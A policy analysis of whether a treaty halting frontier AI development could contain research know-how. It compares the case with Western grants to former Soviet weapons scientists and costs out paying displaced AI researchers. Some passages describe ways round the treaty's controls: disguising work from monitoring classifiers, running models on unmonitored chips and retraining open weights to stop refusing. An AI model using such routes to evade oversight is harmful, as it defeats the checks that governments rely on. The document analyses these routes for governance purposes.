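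Debugging large training runs is unusually well documented. In 2022 Meta published the log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy and made each training step smaller. Two years later, training of the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled all but three of these failures without significant manual work. Somebody restarting after a halt could read the log and perhaps reuse the software, but would have no experience with faults that nobody had recorded.

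Companies usually describe in general terms how they filter and mix training data, and keep the data itself private. Public datasets fill some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study that claimed its best dataset cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, although most older public web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

People can practise data preparation with very little computing power. One exercise, written for a test of AI researchers, is to choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages and train a tiny model on them. The training takes about 10^17 operations, which an H100 chip could perform in under two minutes at its full theoretical speed. The same choices may not suit a frontier model, which needs so much text that its developers may have to accept lower-quality pages.

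The least documented skill is coordinating a team. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* says research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-lasting teams. Departures are already common, and four co-founders of the startup Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. A halt could break up all the frontier teams at once. However, many researchers know how more than one laboratory works because the leading companies hire from the same small group. This could help them form new teams while they were still active.

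### How quickly rivals catch up

Rival laboratories have reproduced some major advances within months and others within a couple of years. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3, two years later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, but did not explain its training in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method. Within days, a group led by a doctoral student at Berkeley reported that it had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a simple number game, for about $30.

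Catching up can also take much less computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for training, a figure some people doubt, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that companies might be able to slow their rivals by keeping data and methods secret, or by developing improvements that work only with their own combination of models and chips. In its model, smaller developers would still catch up in the long run, as long as the field kept sharing some progress.

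These cases are a poor guide to how quickly people could relearn the skills after a long halt. The engineers at Meta and DeepSeek trained models all the time, could use the product they were trying to match, and could hire people with recent experience. After forty years, a new team might have all the papers but nobody who had ever run a large training job.

### Small experiments and large ones

Barnett provides the best evidence on how much research people could do with few chips. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on, and estimated the number of operations in each original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the improvements, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

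The table applies Barnett's figures to 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The times assume the chips run at full theoretical speed, so real experiments might take two or three times as long.

| Improvement | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
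| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps signals inside a network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

Some improvements need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which splits a model's training among many chips, took few operations to develop but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, and several of these do the same calculation more efficiently.

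Barnett's figures cover only the first paper on each improvement. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves. They also leave out post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

The requirements are also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant number of operations. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, enough to occupy the largest unmonitored cluster for two years. But the researchers behind these papers had little reason to use less computing. Barnett expects that a shortage would push people towards smaller experiments and methods that suit smaller systems.

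Gundlach and colleagues show that small experiments can understate how much a new design helps at larger scale. In their tests, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models and grew to several hundredfold by 2023. The latest version of their paper accounts for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version. For small training runs, they put the total gain at under 100-fold.

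An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher with 16 chips might therefore invent something as important as the transformer and abandon it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for these results. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were building ever larger models. If so, researchers under a computing limit might look for methods that favour small runs, and the limit would slow them less than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

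The two studies are compatible. People could probably keep inventing methods throughout a halt, but they would get worse at recognising which ones mattered. They might not notice the decline, much as weapons designers grew too confident in their computer programs when nuclear testing stopped.

The draft treaty would still allow some practice at medium scale, because developers could train models with up to 10^24 FLOP under monitoring, using approved methods. A run of that size would take about a month on a thousand H100s. It would use more compute than the training run for OPT-175B, but only about a fortieth as much as the run for the largest Llama 3 model. Engineers could therefore maintain much of their debugging skill, but not their skill at making 16,000 chips work together. If the authorities later lowered the limit to offset algorithmic progress, these legal runs would shrink too.

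### AI systems that do research

AI systems can now do some of this work without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

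Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The monitoring figure matters more for a halt because people could no longer practise this part of debugging on the largest runs, though noticing a fault is usually easier than fixing it.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, came from people, but that agents had helped produce important insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means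 doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Its eight research problems covered subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Participants described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and compared 20 AI models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

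Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores had doubled only about every 15 months.

The problems were easier than frontier research in some ways, because participants did not have to decide which problem was worth solving and could quickly see from an automatic score whether they were making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four problems were too few to be sure of the effect. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured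 how much the results of identical runs varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to check 540 of the AI submissions for originality. None contained an essential component that was missing from the existing literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the test does not show that people are better at inventing. Because every experiment ran on a single chip, TasteVal provides no evidence on whether AI systems can judge what will work at scale, the skill that people would find hardest to maintain.

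### Why a downloaded model keeps its skill

Human specialists forget, retire and move abroad, but a properly stored copy of an open-weight model will work as well in forty years as it does today, without practice, if suitable chips and software are available. Its owner can run as many copies as the chips allow, and its knowledge would go out of date only slowly during a halt. Scher adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

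The best research models are still closed. Suppose open-weight models were six months behind and their efficiency had doubled every three months, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. The best of them would then be about a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5, or roughly 60% as efficient as the best experts. This is a rough guess, but even a model that efficient would be valuable to a group with no experts of its own.

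A stored model might become more useful without further training. Jaffe and Sherburn found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, tended to choose experiments more efficiently when it did more reasoning. Someone with few chips could therefore make up for some lack of skill by letting the model reason for longer. Better software for managing the model's work might also help.

The model would need chips both to run and to test its ideas. The largest unmonitored cluster has 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold one of the largest open-weight models, so the model would have to stop running whenever its owner wanted the chips for experiments. A smaller or compressed model would leave some chips free. Chips also wear out, but replacements would probably stay in production if the halt let people keep using existing AI.

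People may still have to check the results that AI systems produce. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. Machine learning results are easier to check in one respect, since a test score shows whether a new method worked. But somebody has to choose a good test, and a small group without experts might choose a bad one.

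Scher expects that a secret project will need human experts as well as computing power until AI systems are good enough at research, and only computing power after that. The evidence from OpenAI and TasteVal suggests that AI systems are not yet good enough, but that a project would already need fewer experts than it would have a year or two ago.

### Could developers take the skill out?

Developers could try to keep research skill out of new models by removing text about machine learning from the training data. This would probably have limited success, because AI research depends heavily on general skills, including programming, statistics and careful reading of results. A model that had never seen a machine learning paper would lack many useful facts, but its user could give it the papers.

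Filtering training data seems to work better against narrow factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. Later attempts to train the knowledge back in largely failed, but the models could still use it when it was in the prompt.

A stricter filter, such as Scher's suggested 5% limit on code in the training data, would probably weaken a model's research ability much more than removing papers would. It would also make the model worse at ordinary programming, one of the main uses people would want to keep during a halt.

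Another option is to train models to refuse. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to attempt one of the eight TasteVal problems. Refusal training can work while a company controls access to its model, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Scher considers filtering, refusal and unlearning (further training meant to erase a skill) unreliable at present, but perhaps still worth using.

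None of these methods would change the copies that people already have. Developers would therefore have to start using them before a halt, while still releasing new models, and this would make their products less useful before any treaty required it.

### What the draft treaty did not expect

In a draft published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues aimed to stop AI development before any system could automate AI research. They cited experts whose median forecasts for such a system ranged from 2028 to 2033. Full automation has not happened, but AI systems already do a substantial share of the research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. A halt that started now would come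 after at least part of the automation that the draft was meant to prevent.

The draft would also let people keep using current AI, which Scher and colleagues described as safe. That was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now, when some systems can plan and run experiments. The authorities would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher suggests having automated classifiers check what models write, or restricting chips so that they run only approved models. But users could try to disguise their work from a classifier. Both measures also apply only to monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

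Secret projects would also become harder to find if AI systems did most of the work, because each project would employ fewer people who might report it. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which work best when a project needs many specialists.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. The limits on large training runs have probably weakened least, because those runs still need thousands of chips. The controls on research depend more on timing. If a halt began before anyone released the weights of a model as good at research as Opus 5.5, governments could still try to keep such models secure inside a few companies. After a release, they would have to assume that any determined group had a copy.

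## Did paying former Soviet weapons scientists stop their skills from spreading?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, tens of thousands of weapons specialists lost most of their pay or their work. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. They mostly paid the specialists to do civilian research at home, whereas after the Second World War the victors had hired German specialists and moved them abroad. The programmes cost well over $1 billion. Only a few specialists seem to have gone to the countries the West feared they would. The payments probably helped, but they do not seem to have been the main reason so few went.

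### The fear of an exodus

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that senior scientists earned less than $50 a month. One Moscow institute that had worked on missile defence shrank from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500, and stayed open only by renting four floors to Chinese leather and fur traders. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, killed himself. His staff had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region.

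Nobody knew how many people to worry about. In the early 1990s, the usual estimate in Washington was about 500 people who could lead a weapons programme: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists. Schweitzer argues that most countries seeking such weapons already had leaders and needed specialists to fill in the technical details, especially engineers who could turn a design into a weapon. About a million people had worked on Soviet weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. He thinks 60,000 of them had the years of hands-on experience that other countries lacked.

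The higher estimate takes tacit knowledge into account, but it covers too many people for any programme to employ full time. Recruiters were interested. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company advertising "detailed files of hundreds of former Soviet Union experts" on rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons. Six years later he still did not know whether the company had recruited anyone.

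### The four main programmes

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar centre in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). Both gave research grants to people who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. By March 2001 the centres had received $328.5 million for projects, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Nearly half of it came from the US government.

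The US Energy Department ran two more programmes itself. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) supplemented scientists' salaries at first. It later required each project to have an American company as a partner, to try to create lasting private-sector jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create civilian jobs in the ten closed cities where the Soviet Union had developed and built nuclear weapons, but did not pay scientists directly.

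The table's ISTC totals come from WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, and its STCU totals come from Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). The IPP figure is from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The totals may overlap because some of the Energy Department's money went through the two centres.

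| Programme | Period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | Projects from 1994 | Over 2,700 projects and $850 million by 2010 |
| STCU, Kyiv | Projects from 1995 | Nearly 2,400 projects and $470 million by 2025 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | From 1994 | About $309 million by 2007 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998–2006 | About $16 million committed by the end of 2000 |

The Nuclear Cities Initiative fell furthest short of its plans. *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) describes its original aim as creating 30,000 to 50,000 jobs within five to seven years, at a cost of $550 million. Congress doubted this was feasible. For 2000 it gave the programme $7.5 million of the $30 million requested and limited it to three of the ten cities. The programme ended in 2006, when its agreement with Russia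 expired.

IPP had trouble getting its money to Russia. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Report Criticises Programme to Help Russian Scientists* (1999) reports that auditors found 51% of the money allocated up to June 1998 had stayed within the Energy Department. Congress then limited the department's own laboratories to 35% of the money.

### How a grant reached a scientist

In 2000, Russian weapons scientists who wanted American money from the Moscow centre submitted a proposal through their institute. The Russian government had to approve it and certify which members of the team were senior weapons scientists. The centre checked that the proposal included a work plan, then sent it to the United States and the other funders, which each decided separately whether to fund it.

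In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments checked whether each proposed project conflicted with US policy, for example because the institute worked with Iranian scientists on sensitive subjects. American specialists judged its scientific merit. The officials recommended rejecting any project in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons scientists. They also looked for military uses, and turned down a proposed rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. The centre's governing board then formally approved the projects the funders had chosen.

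The centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, tax free. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. The institute could claim up to 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. The team sent technical and financial reports to the centre, whose staff monitored the work. US Defense Department auditors also checked some projects.

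This system gave the funders good control over the projects but little over the scientists. GAO found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them. The auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. At $22 a day and 21 working days a month, four and a half months paid about $2,100. This was a good income in Russia, but a foreign government could easily offer more.

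IPP grants went through a longer chain of up to seven offices and organisations, which handled the paperwork and money. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited in 2007 described waiting between three months and a year for payment. A scientist whose family needed money immediately would have had little reason to turn down another offer while waiting for a grant that might arrive a year late.

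### What scientists said they would do

The best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' plans comes from a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

Overall, 21% said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among the rest. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, so extra money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing than others. Older scientists, women and people in the Moscow region were less willing.

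With about 300 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points, but the grants may not explain all of it either. Scientists with good reputations and foreign contacts were probably more likely to win grants, and might have been less interested in moving to North Korea anyway. But the centres also tried to fund the people who posed the greatest risk, which could have made the grants look less effective than they were. Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants would be fairer, since both groups had wanted a grant, but only about 70 people in the survey had applied and failed, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied.

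The nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people Western governments worried about most. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate the programme's own work. Recipients who hoped for another grant had a reason to give reassuring answers.

Asking scientists whether they would consider leaving is also a poor way to predict how many will. If the overall figure applied to Schweitzer's 60,000 core specialists, about 12,600 would have been open to working in one of the four countries, but far fewer are known to have done so. Most willing scientists may never have received a serious offer, or may have changed their minds when they did. Some might have gone only for harmless work, since the question covered any job in their field. The survey is therefore some evidence that grants made scientists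 less willing to leave, but very little evidence of how many departures the grants prevented.

### The 2007 audit

The Energy Department measured IPP's success by the number of people paid and jobs created. By April 2007 it reported that the programme had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found complete payment records for 97 of those 207. It concluded that the department had overstated both the number of people supported and the number of jobs created.

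The 97 projects paid 6,453 people, 54% of whom claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. Under the department's guidance, at least 60% of each team should have had such experience before 1991, but 58 projects fell short. Teams could also change after approval. One project to find new biologically active compounds proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152, and the auditors found no sign that the department had checked the additional people.

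The job figures relied on companies and institutes reporting in good faith. One Russian institute was credited with 350 new jobs, but its officials knew of no more than 160, most of them part-time. Another project, on thorium fuel for reactors, was credited with creating 510 jobs. More than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

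The department replied that, according to its financial records for all projects, most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. It said it had since confirmed the figure of 350 jobs, and that part-time work counted because it still involved a scientist in civilian activity. It also pointed out that the auditors had not chosen a representative sample. GAO had acknowledged this limit, but doubted that the department could have analysed every payment record in the time it took to reply.

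Neither side could establish who had worked on weapons. The Russian government would not provide CVs, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law made it illegal to ask participants about their backgrounds. Some of the 54% may have kept quiet about secret work. But the department's checks also failed. An American official was confident that one $250,000 project employed former biological weapons scientists, until its Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department cancelled the project that month.

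GAO also found that 972 of the participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The department argued that projects sometimes needed younger people to succeed and to attract the veterans. GAO thought paying younger scientists could prolong the risk by helping the institutes renew their staff. Both could be right. Young scientists who worked beside experienced weapons designers might pick up some of their tacit knowledge even on a civilian project, so if the aim was for weapons skills to fade, paying institutes to train successors worked against it.

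The programme also had no plan for ending. The State Department had set criteria for deciding when an institute no longer needed help from the two science centres, such as whether it paid salaries regularly. The Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already met them. A senior Russian nuclear official told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant. The Energy Department accepted eight of the eleven recommendations and acknowledged that it should think more about an exit strategy, but rejected the call to reassess whether the programme was needed.

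### What leaked anyway

Reports of leaked expertise vary greatly in quality. The table lists the main cases from the late 1990s that Parrish and Robinson and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describe:

| Reported leak | Origin of the report |
|---|---|
| Two Russian air-defence missile companies sent employees to Iran with false documents | Russia's Federal Security Service |
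| Ukrainian experts gave on-site help with North Korea's missile test of August 1998 | Chinese sources |
| Ukrainian experts helped China develop missiles with several warheads | Russian sources |
| At least five Russian biological weapons scientists went to work in Iran | Russian colleagues, to the *New York Times* |
| A Russian delegation gave Iran information on using plant diseases to destroy crops | The Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* |

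The case of the two missile companies is the most convincing, because the Russian government had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing. In the cases of North Korea and China, the sources blamed another country's experts and may have had political motives. The missile companies also sent their own staff, which a grant to an individual scientist would do little to prevent.

Biological weapons scientists were an especially serious concern. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that their skills had no civilian counterpart. A major laboratory at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996. Its former director, Igor Domaradskij, later wrote that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy, which reportedly did not reply.

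Iran made more effort to recruit them. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, more than they could earn in a year in Russia. Most refused. The institutes' scientists said Iranian visitors usually talked about exchanges or trade, but two said the visitors had explicitly asked them to help develop biological weapons.

The Moscow centre was slow to reach biological weapons scientists. At first it funded nuclear and missile experts almost exclusively, and in 1996 only 4% of its projects involved former biological weapons specialists. Biologists made up 1,055 of its 17,800 grant recipients by early 1999. Four biological institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry had still submitted no proposals by 2001. Some members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons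 teams together. Supporters answered that Russia would do the research anyway, and that it was better to guide the work towards peaceful uses.

Scientists could also share what they knew without emigrating. Schweitzer thought leaks were most likely during short, officially approved trips abroad. Scientists who stayed home could advise a foreign project by email or fax, or sell copies of technical documents. The grants gave scientists a reason to stay in Russia but did little to prevent such leaks, especially since most recipients spent much of the year on other work. AI researchers could share their knowledge remotely even more easily, because much of their work is code.

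Skills could also spread through teaching. In July 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, after the United States complained repeatedly that they were learning missile technology. Western sources made similar accusations against the Bauman Moscow State Technical University. In 1999 researchers found that staff there had a weak grasp of the rules against spreading weapons. Parrish and Robinson point out that the American programmes did not target universities. A professor could accept a grant for peaceful research and still teach missile engineering to foreign students.

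### New countries and old partners

In 2004 the Energy Department extended IPP to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million on its work in Iraq, where dangerous conditions limited it to short projects on subjects such as salt-tolerant wheat. It had spent about $934,000 on its Libyan work, but only $24,000 of this in Libya. The rest paid American laboratories to manage the work. Libya's government was still paying its former weapons scientists, so the department concentrated on converting facilities to civilian uses such as desalination.

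A senior department official told GAO that expanding the programme to new countries was a way to keep it relevant. There were good reasons to find work for Iraqi weapons scientists after the 2003 invasion. But an agency that looks for new countries to work in because its original task is nearly finished has little incentive to declare that task done.

President Dmitri Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would leave the ISTC, and the country later planned to be out by 2015. According to WMD Junction, Russian officials considered the mission complete because most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and the state was again spending more on science. They had also long complained about the centre's tax-free status and worried that it exposed Russia to espionage. Russian scientists supported the centre, but they had lost much of their political influence and could not prevent the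 withdrawal.

The Ukrainian centre has lasted longer. In September 2025 its board approved $16.2 million for that year, with American representatives taking part. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it and 65 other international organisations. The European Union still funds it, but Euromaidan Press notes that the United States was one of the two main donors and that Russia's invasion has displaced more Ukrainian researchers. As the two centres show, a host country or a main donor can withdraw while some specialists still need work, and any scheme meant to last decades would face the same risk.

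### How much credit do the programmes deserve?

The timing suggests that the grants were not the main reason there was no exodus. The press predicted in 1992 that large numbers of specialists would leave, but the Moscow centre did not fund its first projects until 1994 and the Ukrainian one until 1995. Very few left for the countries of concern in the years before that funding, even though their pay had already collapsed. The promise of grants may have persuaded some to wait, but most had to manage without them.

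The grants also reached only some of the specialists at any one time. In 2000, about 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. Even allowing for European and Japanese money, many had no grant that year, and those with grants often had only a few months' work. If only foreign money had kept people at home, far more would probably have left.

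Most had other reasons to stay. Schweitzer mentions loyalty to Russia and to their institutes, awareness of what the weapons could do, and reluctance to accept foreign offers without government permission. Few wanted to leave their families and live in an unfamiliar culture. Those who wanted to work abroad could often try Europe, Israel or the United States instead, and many others went into business at home. In the early 1990s most expected the crisis to end within a few years.

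The last of these reasons weakened as the crisis continued. After the rouble collapsed in August 1998, Schweitzer saw despair turning into desperation, and reports of Iranian recruitment increased. The programmes were much larger by then, so they may have mattered most in these years. Many officials at the institutes GAO visited said the help was particularly useful in the late 1990s. Their testimony is fairly credible because, although they benefited from the money, some of them also said they no longer needed it to prevent scientists from going to hostile countries.

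Known defections are also an incomplete measure of what leaked. Governments may have missed cases or kept them secret, and a scientist who advised Iran by email would probably not appear in any count. Officials at the Moscow centre admitted they could not easily prove that their grants had prevented an exodus. Parrish and Robinson still give the programmes at least part of the credit, which seems reasonable given the survey. Perhaps the grants kept a few seriously tempted scientists from leaving, while most of the others would have stayed anyway.

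Even a small effect could have been worth the cost. The Moscow centre's $850 million supported about 76,000 people over seventeen years, or roughly $11,000 each, and one experienced engineer could have saved a foreign weapons programme years of work. The joint projects also let American scientists into Russian laboratories that had once been top secret, where they could see what some of the former weapons scientists were doing.

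## What could be done with AI researchers whose work became illegal?

Governments could move researchers into permitted jobs, pay them to stay out of prohibited research, limit where they work and travel, or combine these measures. They would also have to check that researchers complied. Soviet weapons scientists had already lost most of their income when Western governments offered them grants, whereas AI researchers would be among the best-paid employees in the world when governments deliberately ended their work.

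### How many people would a halt affect?

In their notes on Article IX, the part of the draft treaty that deals with researchers, Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups:

| Group | Rough number of people |
|---|---|
| Those critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
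| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by first counting the people credited on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They counted 2,708, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail for a count. The estimate of hundreds has weaker support. It reflects a common belief in the industry and a 2025 interview with David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon. Luan said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the very expensive computing that a frontier model needs.

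The figure of 5,000 is probably out of date. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the company's cost at $107,000 per worker each month. The quarterly total and the monthly cost per worker imply about 5,300 employees at Anthropic alone, though many of them are not researchers. A count of everyone who works in AI would be much larger. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a 2025 dataset that covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries and excludes China.

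Most of the people who matter to a halt work for companies in two countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. American organisations released 50 notable models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita.

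Many researchers in the United States come from China. About 90% of Chinese researchers who moved there for a doctorate have historically stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most of the top AI researchers among them still stay, though fewer now seem to be coming. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten undergraduate universities most represented among top researchers at a 2025 AI conference were in China. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still students.

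This concentration would help a treaty led by the United States and China, because those two governments already have authority over most of the people concerned. The large number of students would also help, because somebody who has not finished a degree can change subject easily, whereas a senior researcher would be giving up a career. But a treaty that left out Switzerland or Singapore would not cover the skilled people and willing employers there.

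### What work could they move to?

It would be easiest to redirect people who already do something close to permitted work. Scher expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep providing their existing models to customers, so they would still need engineers to run, fix and secure those models. Other researchers could work on applications that the draft treaty encourages, such as drug discovery. The pay would probably be lower, since investors have been funding work on more capable systems.

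Money is also only part of what these people want. Top researchers told Axios they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A halt would reduce all three. Japan's aircraft engineers had difficult problems to solve on the railways, and AI researchers would probably need comparably difficult work, because few would stay long in a job like adding a chatbot to an insurer's website.

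Safety research would give these researchers harder problems, and a halt meant to allow time for alignment would need a great many people working on it. The work would also keep them close to prohibited methods, so most of it would have to be controlled research. Some people who are very good at making training runs efficient may have little talent for alignment, and expanding the field quickly would require experienced supervisors, who are scarce.

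Verification would use their knowledge most directly, because an inspector has to recognise unfamiliar training methods in other people's code, and few people outside frontier AI could do this. But if 100 organisations each had five resident auditors, there would be only 500 auditing jobs, and even with a few hundred more people reviewing papers, most of the 5,000 researchers would be left without a post. Former colleagues might also be reluctant to report each other, so auditors should probably not inspect their old employers.

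None of these moves would free a researcher from supervision. Article IX covers people who are "presently working in adjacent areas" as well as those who used to do restricted research. Someone who moved from frontier training to medical AI could still expect interviews and questions about their employment.

### What would it cost to pay them?

Governments could pay researchers who did not find suitable work. A stipend would support them whether or not they did other work. Alternatively, governments could employ them at a supervised institute, where they would stay in practice. The authorities would then know much more about what the researchers were doing, but would also preserve the skill that the halt was meant to contain.

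Suppose each person received $300,000 a year. Paying 5,000 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, and paying 70,000 would cost $21 billion. The first sum is less than Anthropic's staff cost in a single quarter. The table also gives the cost at Anthropic's average of about $1.28 million per employee per year:

| People paid | At $300,000 each | At Anthropic's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $150 million | $640 million |
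| 5,000 | $1.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 70,000 | $21 billion | $90 billion |

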